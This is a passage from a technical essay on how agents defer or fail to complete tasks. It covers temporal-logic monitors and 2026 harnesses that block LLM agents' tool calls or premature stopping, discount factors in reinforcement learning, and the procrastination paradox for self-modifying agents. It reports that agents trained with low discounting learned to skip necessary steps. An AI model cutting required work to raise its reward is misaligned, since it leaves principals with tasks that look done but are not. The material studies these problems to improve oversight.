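Prompt-LTL doesn't solve the monitor's problem, because the claim that a bound exists is still a liveness property. After any finite record, some *k* is at least as long as every wait so far, and the agent might keep within that *k* from then on. Prompt-LTL is useful to a designer who can examine a model of the agent before it runs, but a manager who has only the agent's record needs a specific value of *k*.

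Neider and colleagues make the verdicts less stark by using five grades. A trace gets the top grade if replies always come at most *k* steps apart, and the second if they do so only from some point onwards. It gets the third if replies keep coming forever but never stay within that limit for good. The fourth grade is for traces with only finitely many replies, and the lowest is for those with none. The agent with the growing waits gets the middle grade, since its replies never stop but the gaps between them eventually exceed *k* steps and keep growing.

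Checking a finished design against a Prompt-LTL formula is no harder, in the worst case, than checking it against an LTL formula. Kupferman and colleagues showed this by adding a marker that keeps switching between red and blue. They replaced "within *k* steps" with "before the colour has changed twice", which ordinary LTL can express. If no stretch of one colour lasts longer than *k* steps, no wait lasts longer than 2*k* steps.

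When the task is to build a system that meets a specification whatever its surroundings do, finding the smallest bound *k* on the wait can be harder than deciding whether any bound works. Tentrup, Weinert and Zimmermann (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time*, report that the decision takes doubly exponential time, as it does for LTL, but that the best exact method they knew of for finding the smallest *k* was exponentially slower. They showed how to find a bound at most twice the smallest in doubly exponential time. They also found that using more memory can sometimes shorten the wait. Some specifications can be met either by a system with a single memory state and an exponentially long wait, or by an enormous system with no wait.

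An agent may have a good reason to wait, such as to learn more before it acts. In *Prompt Delay*, Klein and Zimmermann (2016) analysed games in which a player may hold back its moves to see more of what its opponent does. This lookahead lets the player meet some specifications it could not otherwise meet. For goals written in Prompt-LTL, the player gains nothing by extending the lookahead beyond a certain limit. However, that limit can be triply exponential in the length of the specification, which is too large to be useful as a review date.

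### When other processes control the schedule

An agent can promise to reply promptly only if it gets regular turns to act. Suppose ten agents share a harness that runs one at a time, and one agent needs three turns to answer a complaint. If the harness leaves longer and longer gaps between that agent's turns, the waits for its answers will grow without limit, even though it never wastes a turn.

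Computer scientists call a schedule fair if it does not neglect any process forever. One common version requires every process to get a turn infinitely often. This guarantees that a reply comes eventually, but not that it comes promptly, because the gaps between turns can still grow.

*Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann, 2019) therefore uses a stronger condition. A run is globally *b*-bounded fair if, for every moment *m*, every process moves at least once from *m* through *m* + *b*. If *b* is 9, each agent moves at least once in any ten consecutive steps, so an agent that needs three turns can reply within thirty steps. Under this condition, a system satisfies a prompt requirement if there is a suitable *k* for each value of *b*.

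They also proved a more general result for Prompt-LTL without the "next" operator. If a new schedule makes each stretch of unchanging states at most *d* times as long, a requirement that held with bound *k* still holds with bound *d* × *k*. A harness that runs an agent half as often can therefore double its reply times but cannot make them unbounded.

Bounded fairness is a demanding assumption because it requires a process to move, and a scheduled process may still be unable to. Jacobs and colleagues describe processes that share data, where one process can write only when no other is reading or writing. An agent trying to update a shared archive could get a turn every minute and find the archive busy every time. A manager would need to know whether an agent had any chance to act before blaming it for a late reply.

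### Giving the trace an end

Another repair is to treat the trace as finite. In LTL over finite traces, often written LTLf, F *p* means that *p* is true at some step before the trace ends. If an agent's run ends and the invoices are still in the old archive, the agent has broken F *moved*.

The agent with the growing waits has an endless trace, so someone must cut it off before this logic applies. If the run ends on day 365, the 26th complaint is still open and the agent has violated its duty. If it ends on day 376, when the reply goes out, the agent has satisfied it. During the cycle for complaint number *n*, the agent would fail on *n* of the *n* + 1 possible stopping days. The verdict depends on whether a complaint is open at the end, and long waits that ended in a reply don't count against the agent.

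Amjad and colleagues warn against confusing a finished run with the observed part of an unfinished one. A booking assistant that handles one trip and stops leaves a complete finite trace. But if an agent watches an inbox all year, Tuesday's log is only the beginning of a longer trace, and a complaint still open that evening may get its reply on Wednesday.

A more cautious monitor can reflect this difference by splitting the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false", as *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes. It could report "presumably false" while a complaint is open and "presumably true" once the agent has answered it. The manager can then see what is outstanding, but for the agent with the growing waits, the verdict would switch back and forth forever.

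### Monitoring language-model agents

Several systems from 2026 apply these ideas to agents that use tools. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules such as G(search → F cite), which means that the agent must eventually cite something after every search. Their harness can check each tool call before it runs and block it if it would definitely break a rule. A rule that only requires something to happen eventually can't be broken before the run ends, so the harness checks it afterwards.

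That delay matters if the agent stops too early, because by then it is too late to put things right. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, deal with this by intervening when the agent tries to finish. One of their examples is a company's rules for business travel. An agent must check the distance before booking anything, and it may not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 km. An agent could obey both rules by checking the distance and then stopping, so the specification also requires a successful booking:

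F(train booked ∨ flight booked)

Here ∨ means "or". In MENTOR, a duty like this is open until the agent fulfils it. While any duty is open, the software blocks the agent's attempts to end the run, reminds it what remains, and suggests a useful next call. To prevent an endless loop, the software stops blocking these attempts once the agent reaches a preset number of calls.

Anand and colleagues ran each test task five times and measured the percentage of tasks on which an agent succeeded every time. With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, from 55% to 64% on airline tasks and from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. The standard errors on these scores are about five to eight percentage points, so Haiku's gains could be due to chance.

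These results don't show how much the open duties contributed, because MENTOR also blocks forbidden calls and corrects their details. A comparison with AgentSpec, which blocks calls but does not guide the agent towards finishing, gives some indication. Anand and colleagues used MENTOR's translation process to produce the rules for AgentSpec. On one set of tasks, the model Gemma 4 scored 51% with no safeguards, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. The ten-point difference between the tools is small relative to the uncertainty, but it fits what Anand and colleagues saw in the records, where agents without guidance often repeated the same blocked call.

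Another version of MENTOR directly makes the tokens of a useful call more likely, and the boost grows with every step on which the agent passes over that call. An agent that keeps rechecking the distance therefore becomes increasingly likely to book. This discourages deferral without setting a date, but it does not guarantee that the agent will act by any particular step.

Software can also look for missing actions before an agent starts. *CaMeLoT* (2026) uses a branching-time relative of LTL to do this for an agent that writes out a full plan in advance. In a test based on a security analyst's work, one of its rules covers plans that create a ticket but never resolve or escalate it. Software can find this fault without waiting because it can inspect the whole plan. The check is less useful for an agent that decides what to do as it goes along.

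### Choosing the bound

For a manager watching an agent, the most useful of these repairs is a definite time limit, because it lets a monitor tell when the agent becomes late. But G(request → F≤*k* reply) is a well-formed formula whether *k* is one day or a thousand. The right number depends on facts outside the logic, such as how long a supplier will wait before selling to someone else. MENTOR's limit on calls, for example, determines when the software will let the agent stop without a booking, but it is unrelated to when the traveller needs to leave.

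## How discounting future reward acts as a deadline

Unlike a formula, reinforcement learning can impose a time limit that nobody wrote down. It trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes part of its situation and acts, and a program returns a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. For the invoices, a designer might set a reward of 1 for the step at which the last invoice reaches the new archive, and 0 for every other step.

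An agent with this reward has no reason to hurry, because its total reward is 1 whether it finishes on the first day or after ten years, just as both histories satisfy F moved.

The standard remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward after one step, and so on, the agent maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

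With γ at 0.99, moving the invoices is worth 1 now, 0.99 after one step and about 0.90 after ten. Sooner is now better.

### A half-life of 69 steps

A reward loses half its value after *n* steps if γ^*n* = 1/2, which gives *n* = ln(1/2) / ln γ, or about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls this the effective horizon, because the rewards within it carry half the weight the agent gives its whole future. Choosing γ sets this horizon, and Hutter describes it as an illusion that discounting avoids the choice. The horizon in hours or days also depends on how long a step lasts.

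| γ per step | Half-life in steps | If a step takes ten seconds | If a step takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 | About 2 minutes | About two weeks |
| 0.99 | 69 | About 11 minutes | About ten weeks |
| 0.999 | 693 | Almost 2 hours | Almost two years |

The discount factor can also represent a risk. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that one can justify a constant discount factor by supposing that the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. With a factor of 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance at each step of dying before it can collect any later reward.

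A factor of 0.99 per day is correct for an archive with a 1% chance of failing each day. But an agent that takes 200 steps a day would need a factor of about 0.99995 per step. If its designer used 0.99 per step instead, a one-day delay would reduce the reward's value by 87%.

A discount factor thus acts as a soft deadline. The agent is never late, but each step of delay removes the same fraction of the task's remaining value. Other work can still outweigh that loss. Suppose that moving the invoices today means giving up a request that expires tonight, and that the agent's next free day is ten days away. With a daily factor of 0.99, waiting keeps about 90% of the invoices' value, so the agent should move them today only if the request is worth less than about a tenth as much. If every day brings an expiring request worth more than the invoices, the agent will never move them, whatever the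 discount factor.

Designers can set such a deadline without much thought. GiGPO, a method for training language-model agents, discounts future reward by a factor of 0.95 per turn by default, which gives the reward a half-life of 13.5 turns. According to *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GiGPO's developers adopted that value without testing its effect.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1, which means no discounting, so a correct answer earns the same reward however long it takes. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) points out that this removes the incentive to solve problems quickly, and that other researchers compensate by adjusting the maximum number of turns, which is a hard deadline. Liu, Sims and colleagues trained a small language model to guess a number between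 1 and 50, with a hint of "higher" or "lower" after each guess. With lower discount factors, the model took fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 that they give as the optimum for repeatedly halving the range.

### Why no fixed amount of practice is enough

Discounting also makes some goals easier to learn. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every environment for a formula such as F moved, unless a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. Near-optimal here means that the agent's chance of satisfying the formula is within some margin ε of the best possible. The algorithm may fail to achieve this with a small probability δ, but the amount of practice it needs must depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

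The counterexample uses two environments that look alike. In the invoice example, suppose the new archive has two upload routes, A and B, and almost every attempt on either returns "try again". In the first environment, each attempt on route A has a small chance *p* of moving the invoices, and each attempt on route B has the same chance of locking the agent out forever. In the second environment, the routes are swapped.

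An agent that always uses the right route will move the invoices with probability 1, however small *p* is, because it can keep trying. An agent that always uses the wrong one is certain to lock itself out. The agent therefore has to find out which environment it is in, and "try again" tells it nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The chance that *N* practice attempts all return "try again" is (1 − *p*)^*N*.
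2. If they do, the agent can only guess, and in at least one of the two environments its guess is wrong at least half the time.
3. In that environment, its chance of failing is at least ½(1 − *p*)^*N*.
4. To keep this below δ, it needs *N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*).

For an 80% chance of success, the agent needs at least 1,609 attempts if *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, and about 161,000 if *p* is one in a hundred thousand. Any number of attempts the designer fixes in advance will be too small for some values of *p*.

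Yang and colleagues extended this construction to every LTL formula that no fixed number of steps can settle. That includes safety properties such as G ¬deleted, because a route that never deleted anything during practice might still delete something once in a million attempts. Adding a deadline to the goal removes the problem, since "moved within ten steps" is learnable. They also tested existing algorithms on the two environments, with *p* between 0.1 and 0.001, and found that the amount of practice needed for a 90% chance of near-optimal behaviour rose steeply as *p* fell.

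This result describes the worst case. In a real office, an agent might learn from the archive's manual which route works, and many environments contain no rare events that matter so much. But an agent can't tell from its practice record that it has met every rare event that matters.

### Two ways to recover a guarantee

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) changes the goal by attaching a discount factor λ to each temporal operator. The formula F_λ moved is worth λ^*n* if the move first happens at step *n*, and 0 if it never happens. The formula G_λ online is worth 1 − λ^*n* if the archive first goes offline at step *n*, so a late failure is better than an early one.

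An algorithm can learn such goals with a proven guarantee. It picks a number of steps *T* of at least log ε / log λ, after which nothing can change the score by more than ε, and solves the problem for those *T* steps only. With λ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the soft deadline set by discounting becomes a hard one at step 459, and the algorithm disregards everything after it.

In the example of the two upload routes, discounting works by making the difficult cases unimportant. If *p* is one in a hundred thousand and λ is 0.99, always using the right route is worth only about 0.001, because success will probably come so late. The wrong route is worth 0, so the difference is small enough that either choice counts as near-optimal. A manager willing to wait for the hundred-thousandth attempt would not consider the wrong route near-optimal.

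Discounting can also change what a formula means. "The old archive is always online, and eventually it goes offline" is a contradiction in ordinary LTL. In discounted LTL, with λ at 0.99, the formula's score is the lower of 1 − 0.99^*k* and 0.99^*k* if the archive goes offline at step *k*. The best policy scores about one half. It keeps the archive online for 69 steps and then switches it off, although nobody specified that timing.

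A designer may want different discount factors for different parts of a goal, since some delays matter more than others. Alur and colleagues showed that the best policy may then need unlimited memory, because how long the agent should spend on a later stage can depend on exactly how long an earlier one took. If all parts of the goal share one factor, finite memory is enough.

The other way is to keep the goal and give the algorithm more information about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) does this with one extra parameter, the ε-recurrence time. An agent that follows a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states will eventually enter a group of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. A policy's recurrence time is the smallest number of steps *T* such that, with probability at least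 1 − ε, the agent has visited every state in some such group twice within *T* steps. The parameter is the largest such *T* over all policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

With the two upload routes, the final groups are "moved" and "locked out", and the recurrence time is roughly how long the agent may have to wait to reach either one. If ε is 5%, that time is about 3,000 steps when *p* is one in a thousand and 300,000 when *p* is one in a hundred thousand. The algorithm can use the recurrence time to set how long it practises before ruling out a rare event.

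The algorithm practises in runs of *T* steps and counts where each action leads. Until it has tried an action often enough, it treats the action as leading to success, so it explores. The amount of practice it needs grows only polynomially with *T*, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. In a test on a small grid with a recurrence time of 19 steps, every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal.

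A designer who doesn't know the recurrence time can calculate an upper limit on it from the smallest probability of any possible transition. This limit can be far above the true value. For the two upload routes, when *p* is one in a thousand, the limit is about 22 billion steps, while the true recurrence time is about 3,000.

Unlike a discount factor, the recurrence time describes the environment rather than the designer's preferences, and it doesn't change the goal. Perez and colleagues make an "eventually" goal learnable, but because the goal is unchanged, it still gives the agent no reason to finish sooner.

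### Planning windows that keep moving

An agent with a constant discount factor also keeps to its plans as time passes. Suppose an agent weights rewards by how far off they are, with weight *d*₀ for today, *d*₁ for tomorrow and *d*₂ for the day after. Today it compares rewards on the next two days using the ratio *d*₂/*d*₁, but tomorrow it will compare the same two rewards using *d*₁/*d*₀. If the ratios differ, the agent will reverse its preference between some pairs of rewards. Strotz showed in 1955 that, among schemes of this kind, only a constant discount factor avoids such reversals. Hyperbolic discounting, which some researchers use to explain people's bias towards the present, allows them. Lattimore and Hutter extended the analysis to agents whose discounting changes with age.

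A moving planning window, which gives full weight to rewards in the next few steps and none to later ones, can do much more damage. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent with a two-step window whose reward for acting grows the longer it waits. Suppose the new archive's import tool improves daily, so that moving the invoices is worth 1/2 on day 1, 2/3 on day 2, and *k*/(*k* + 1) on day *k*. On day 1, the agent plans to move them on day 2, when the reward will be higher. On day 2, it puts the move off to day 3 for the same reason. This repeats every day, so the agent never moves the invoices and earns nothing.

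Lengthening the window doesn't stop the agent from putting off the action. With a thirty-day window, it plans on day 1 to act on day 30, and on day 2 to act on day 31.

With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the agent does act. Each day's delay reduces the reward's value by 1%, and from day 9 onwards the tool's daily improvement no longer exceeds that loss. The agent moves the invoices on day 9, for a reward of 0.9, or on day 10, which is equally good. An agent that counts all rewards up to a fixed date, such as day 30, also sticks to its plan and moves the invoices on day 30, but its designer has to know the date beforehand.

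Chess programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter say serious trouble seems rare in such programs, presumably because most such games don't reward waiting in this way. An office agent would have a moving window if its harness asked it every morning to plan only the next two days, and office work sometimes gets a little easier if it is put off.

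Hutter also describes non-constant discounts that still keep plans stable, because each weight is tied to a date rather than to a distance from today. If the weight of step *k* is 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), the agent's effective horizon at step *k* is *k* steps, so it looks further ahead as it gets older. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents this as having some appeal, because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance. However, if a task has no deadline, the agent has less reason to act promptly as it ages. With one step per day, one more day's delay reduces the discounted reward by about 17% on day 10, 2% on day 100 and 0.2% on day 1,000.

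### When discounting rewards the wrong work

A principal who sets no deadline may care far more about getting the job right than about getting it done quickly. Suppose an agent can move the invoices by a quick method that takes 10 steps and works 80% of the time, or by a careful method that takes 40 steps and always works. The values of the two methods are:

| γ per step | Quick method | Careful method |
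|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.72 | 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.8 × 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.79 | 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96 |

At 0.99, training would favour the method that fails one time in five. The manager never asked for that trade.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, argue that discounting sacrifices success for speed only when the discount is too large. They proved that, for tasks of limited length and a finite set of policies, if the discount factor is close enough to 1, the best policy still has the highest possible chance of success, and speed only breaks ties. In the example, the factor has to exceed about 0.9926. In their experiments on mathematics problems, discounting shortened language models' reasoning substantially without reducing accuracy. However, how close the factor must be to 1 depends on the task, so a designer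 who trains one agent for many tasks needs a factor that suits the most demanding of them.

Ma and colleagues found that agents can complete fewer tasks when the factor is too low. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps in which tasks can take dozens of operations. Raising the factor from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of tasks completed by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points, with the largest gain for the largest model. Results varied between training runs, and the 3-point gain is small enough to be chance. Discounting had made the small and medium models' attempts 9% and 20% shorter than those of a standard undiscounted method. The drop in completed tasks was mainly among medium and hard ones, where the agents had learned to leave out necessary steps.

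The number-guessing game had a different result because the quickest strategy, halving the range, is also reliable. In AppWorld, as with faded invoices, an agent can often save time only by skipping necessary work.

Lattimore and Hutter mention the alternative of leaving γ at 1 and representing the drawbacks and risks of delay in the environment. For the invoices, the designer could subtract a little reward each time someone has to search both archives, and include the chance that the old archive fails. The agent would then hurry only as much as those drawbacks and risks justify, provided the designer had estimated them correctly.

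## The procrastination paradox: trusting a later self to act

If an agent doesn't discount the future and delay has no other downside, waiting is harmless as long as the agent eventually acts. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that an agent can prove at every step that waiting is safe and, as a result, never act.

The agent in their example has a single goal, which is that a certain button gets pressed. It doesn't care when, so it has nothing to gain from pressing later rather than sooner. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces exactly the same choice at the next step, running the same program, and the steps never run out. The agent reasons as follows:

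1. Suppose the agent does nothing now. At the next step, it will either press the button or do nothing again.
2. It will do nothing again only if it has found an argument that it will still press the button later.
3. If it has found such an argument, it will press the button later.
4. Either way, it will press the button at some point.
5. It is therefore fine to do nothing now.

So the agent does nothing, and the same thing happens at every later step, so that it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always plans to do some work later.

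The error is in line 3, which assumes that any argument the agent accepts at the next step will be correct. The argument at the next step is the same, so its line 3 relies on the argument at the step after that. Each argument is correct if the next one is, but none of them includes a step at which the agent presses the button.

### The argument as a formal proof

Fallenstein and Soares made this precise with an agent with two main parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester is a clever program that its designers don't fully trust. It proposes an action and supplies a formal proof that this action is at least as good as a default action, called the fallback. The verifier only checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the suggested action; otherwise it takes the fallback. All proofs use one fixed theory *T*, a set of axioms and rules of inference. If everything *T* proves is true,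 the agent always does at least as well as the fallback.

In the button example, action 1 is pressing the button, action 0 is doing nothing, and the fallback is action 1. The expected utilities are:

EU(1) = 1

EU(0) = EU(the action the agent takes at the next step)

To do nothing, the agent needs a proof that EU(0) ≥ EU(1). It can construct one if *T* includes the following axiom for every statement φ:

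If *T* proves φ, then φ is true.

This is the trust axiom. It lets the agent rely on whatever its successor proves, where the successor is simply the same agent one step later. The proof has four steps:

1. At the next step, the verifier either accepts a proof or rejects what the suggester offers.
2. If it rejects it, the agent presses the button, which is worth 1.
3. If it accepts a proof, then *T* proves that the chosen action is worth at least EU(1). By the trust axiom, the action really is worth at least 1.
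4. EU(0) equals the value of the next action, so EU(0) ≥ 1 = EU(1).

The verifier accepts this proof at every step, so the agent always does nothing. The second equation then reduces to EU(0) = EU(0), which is true for any value of EU(0). Since the agent never presses the button, the real value of doing nothing is 0, but the agent has used the trust axiom to prove that it is at least 1.

### Why a theory cannot establish its own reliability

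The trust axiom causes trouble well beyond the button. If φ is the statement "0 = 1", the axiom becomes "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". This amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of this kind that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A theory with the trust axiom about itself is therefore inconsistent, so it proves every statement, true or false.

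By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ" for a statement φ, then *T* proves φ. A theory with the trust axiom would therefore prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback.

The obvious remedy is to drop the axiom. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. The third step of the proof fails because the agent can show that ZFC will have proved the next action to be worth at least 1, but can't conclude that it is. Without a valid proof, the agent takes the fallback and presses the button at once.

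The agent also can't approve changes to itself that are obviously safe. Suppose it could switch to a suggester that finds proofs twice as fast, while keeping the same theory, verifier and fallback. To approve the switch, it must prove that the new version will never choose an action worse than the fallback. The new version will depart from the fallback only when ZFC proves that another action is at least as good. So the agent again has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that ZFC proves it, and it can't. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013.

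Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives a simpler example. A machine is allowed to take some action once it has established a statement *A*, and it builds an assistant to look for proofs in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports a proof of *A*, the machine knows that *A* is provable but can't infer *A* from that, so it has to check the proof line by line even though it already knows the result. A designer could fix this case by letting the machine act on "*A* is provable" as well as on *A*. Letting the assistant act for itself is much harder, because the machine would have to approve in advance every judgement the assistant might make.

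The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than staying as it is. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If it were, the unchanged machine might accept a faulty proof and happen to adopt the best possible policy. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite.

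Löb's theorem isn't only about mathematical proof. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, derives it for belief, for an agent that meets four conditions:

- It can consider sentences that refer to themselves.
- It believes whatever follows from its beliefs.
- It believes every theorem of its logic.
- Whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it.

The most widely used logic of belief includes the last three conditions and an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that if self-reference is added, one can derive that the agent does believe a contradiction. No person or language model believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so this is a problem for idealised models of agents more than for real agents.

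### Chains of theories

An agent can get past the obstacle if its successor uses a weaker theory than its own. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆. The seventh successor uses *T*₀ and can't justify another by the same argument.

Such an agent can put off pressing the button seven times, and then it has to press it. Its argument for waiting is now correct, because the chain of reasoning ends with an agent that acts. The theory's number is the number of deferrals the agent has left. But that number also limits useful changes, and Fallenstein and Soares don't consider this a satisfactory solution.

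An agent that is to keep improving indefinitely needs an endless chain of theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed one from consistent theories, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true. In a separate report, also from 2013, Yudkowsky showed that no such chain can consist of sound theories, meaning theories that prove only true statements. This is known as the procrastination theorem. To see why it holds, suppose that a program can generate the chain, and that agent *n* uses theory *T*ₙ and presses the button unless *T*ₙ proves that a later agent will press it.

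1. *T*ₙ can prove that agent *n* + 1 either presses the button or does not.
2. If agent *n* + 1 presses it, an agent later than *n* has pressed it.
3. If agent *n* + 1 does not press it, that is because *T*ₙ₊₁ proves that an even later agent will. *T*ₙ includes the axiom that whatever *T*ₙ₊₁ proves is true, so an even later agent will press it.
4. Either way, *T*ₙ has proved that a later agent will press the button, so agent *n* does not press it.
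5. This holds for every *n*. No agent ever presses the button, and every theory on the list has proved something false.

The theories can still be consistent, because "a later agent will press the button" is an "eventually" statement. No finite number of agents that do nothing can refute it, just as a monitor cannot tell from any finite record that an agent has violated F *moved*.

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, found an endless chain that avoids this result by asking for less. Each theory consists of ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom:

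*T*ₙ: if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then *T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular *n*, a routine calculation shows whether *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, no number does, so each theory proves that the next one is consistent.

Because *T*ₙ proves that *T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent, the agent can rely on its successor's "never" statements. Suppose *T*ₙ₊₁ falsely proved that an agent will never destroy the world. The agent would then destroy the world at some definite step. Assuming the world is computable, *T*ₙ₊₁ could also prove this by direct calculation and would contradict itself, which *T*ₙ rules out. The same argument doesn't work for "eventually" statements, because no single step shows them to be false. The chain therefore works for safety properties (which logicians call Π₁ statements) but not for liveness properties.

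An agent on this chain can't use the paradoxical argument to put off pressing the button. If it found another proof that a later agent would press the button, that proof would be correct, because all the theories on the chain are sound.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that discounting makes the chain more useful because it turns a comparison between two actions into a "never" statement. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the discount factors add up to a finite total, and the rewards and discount factors are rational numbers that a program can compute. If a rewrite is worse than the fallback, a finite calculation will find a step at which the rewrite's reward so far, plus the most it could still earn, is less than the fallback has already earned. "The rewrite is at least as good" therefore means that there is never such a step. Under these conditions, an agent can approve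 an unlimited series of rewrites, though Fallenstein and Soares only outline the proof.

Discounting also gets the button pressed. The claim that waiting is just as good is then false, so a sound theory can't prove it.

Weaver doubts that the usual version of the problem of letting a second agent act has a standard solution. Weaver's proposal gives each agent a numbered standard of proof, one lower than the previous agent's. Ordinary whole numbers would eventually pass zero, so the numbers have no definite values, and Weaver accepts that the system is nonstandard. It resembles the countdown from *T*₇, except that it never reaches the agent that has to act.

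Software that modifies itself can avoid some of these difficulties if the check stays outside the part that changes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. A language model can propose a change to one level, but a separate proof checker accepts it only if it comes with a proof that everything that worked before still works in the same way. One accepted change makes the expression (2 3 4) evaluate to 24 by treating a number in first position as an instruction to multiply. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The rules for accepting changes can also change, but only through the check one level up. This approach still depends on trusting the proof checker, and Amin lists the theory of repeated self-reference as an open question.

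### Reflective oracles

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't have to satisfy Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to outline proofs that certain agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents maximise expected utility and choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. The proofs assume that only an agent's outward behaviour affects its utility. One of them also assumes that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". An agent that leaves the button to its successors forever is failing to coordinate with itself, so that proof excludes the procrastination paradox by assumption.

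Replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough to prevent the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that it arises in almost the same form in a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed in 2013. The reason is easier to see in the simpler setting of reflective oracles.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced reflective oracles to deal with programs that try to predict each other. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that predicts the other by running its code, neither ever finishes, because each simulation starts another.

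A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where *M* may itself consult the oracle. Its answers follow three rules:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

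The third rule lets the oracle handle a program built to contradict it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time and no half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is an oracle that follows the rules for every program certain to finish with an output of 0 or 1. They also showed that agents that use it to maximise expected utility play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

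No computer could be such an oracle, but *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that a limit-computable one exists. A program can make a series of guesses that converge on this oracle's behaviour, though it cannot in general tell how close it has come. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to players who reason about each other's reasoning, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies them to agents that are part of the world they predict.

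In the oracle version of the button problem, there is one agent for each step. Let *a*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* presses the button, and let *b*ᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent *i* or a later agent presses it. Agent *i* asks the oracle about *b*ᵢ₊₁. If *b*ᵢ₊₁ is less than 1, waiting is risky, so the agent presses. If *b*ᵢ₊₁ is exactly 1, pressing and waiting are equally good, and it may do either. It follows that every *b*ᵢ equals 1:

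1. Suppose some *b*ᵢ were less than 1.
2. A press by an agent after *i* counts towards *b*ᵢ as well, so *b*ᵢ₊₁ can't be greater than *b*ᵢ. It would also be less than 1.
3. Agent *i* would then be certain to press the button, which would make *b*ᵢ equal to 1. This contradicts the first line.

The oracle thus predicts with certainty at every step that an agent will press the button, so every agent can wait. If they all wait, every *a*ᵢ is 0, and the only remaining requirement is that *b*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ₊₁, which holds because both are 1. The oracle's predictions therefore satisfy all its rules even though no agent ever presses the button.

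The rules also allow an oracle under which every agent presses the button. They require only that each prediction agree with the next, just as EU(0) = EU(0) holds for any value of EU(0).

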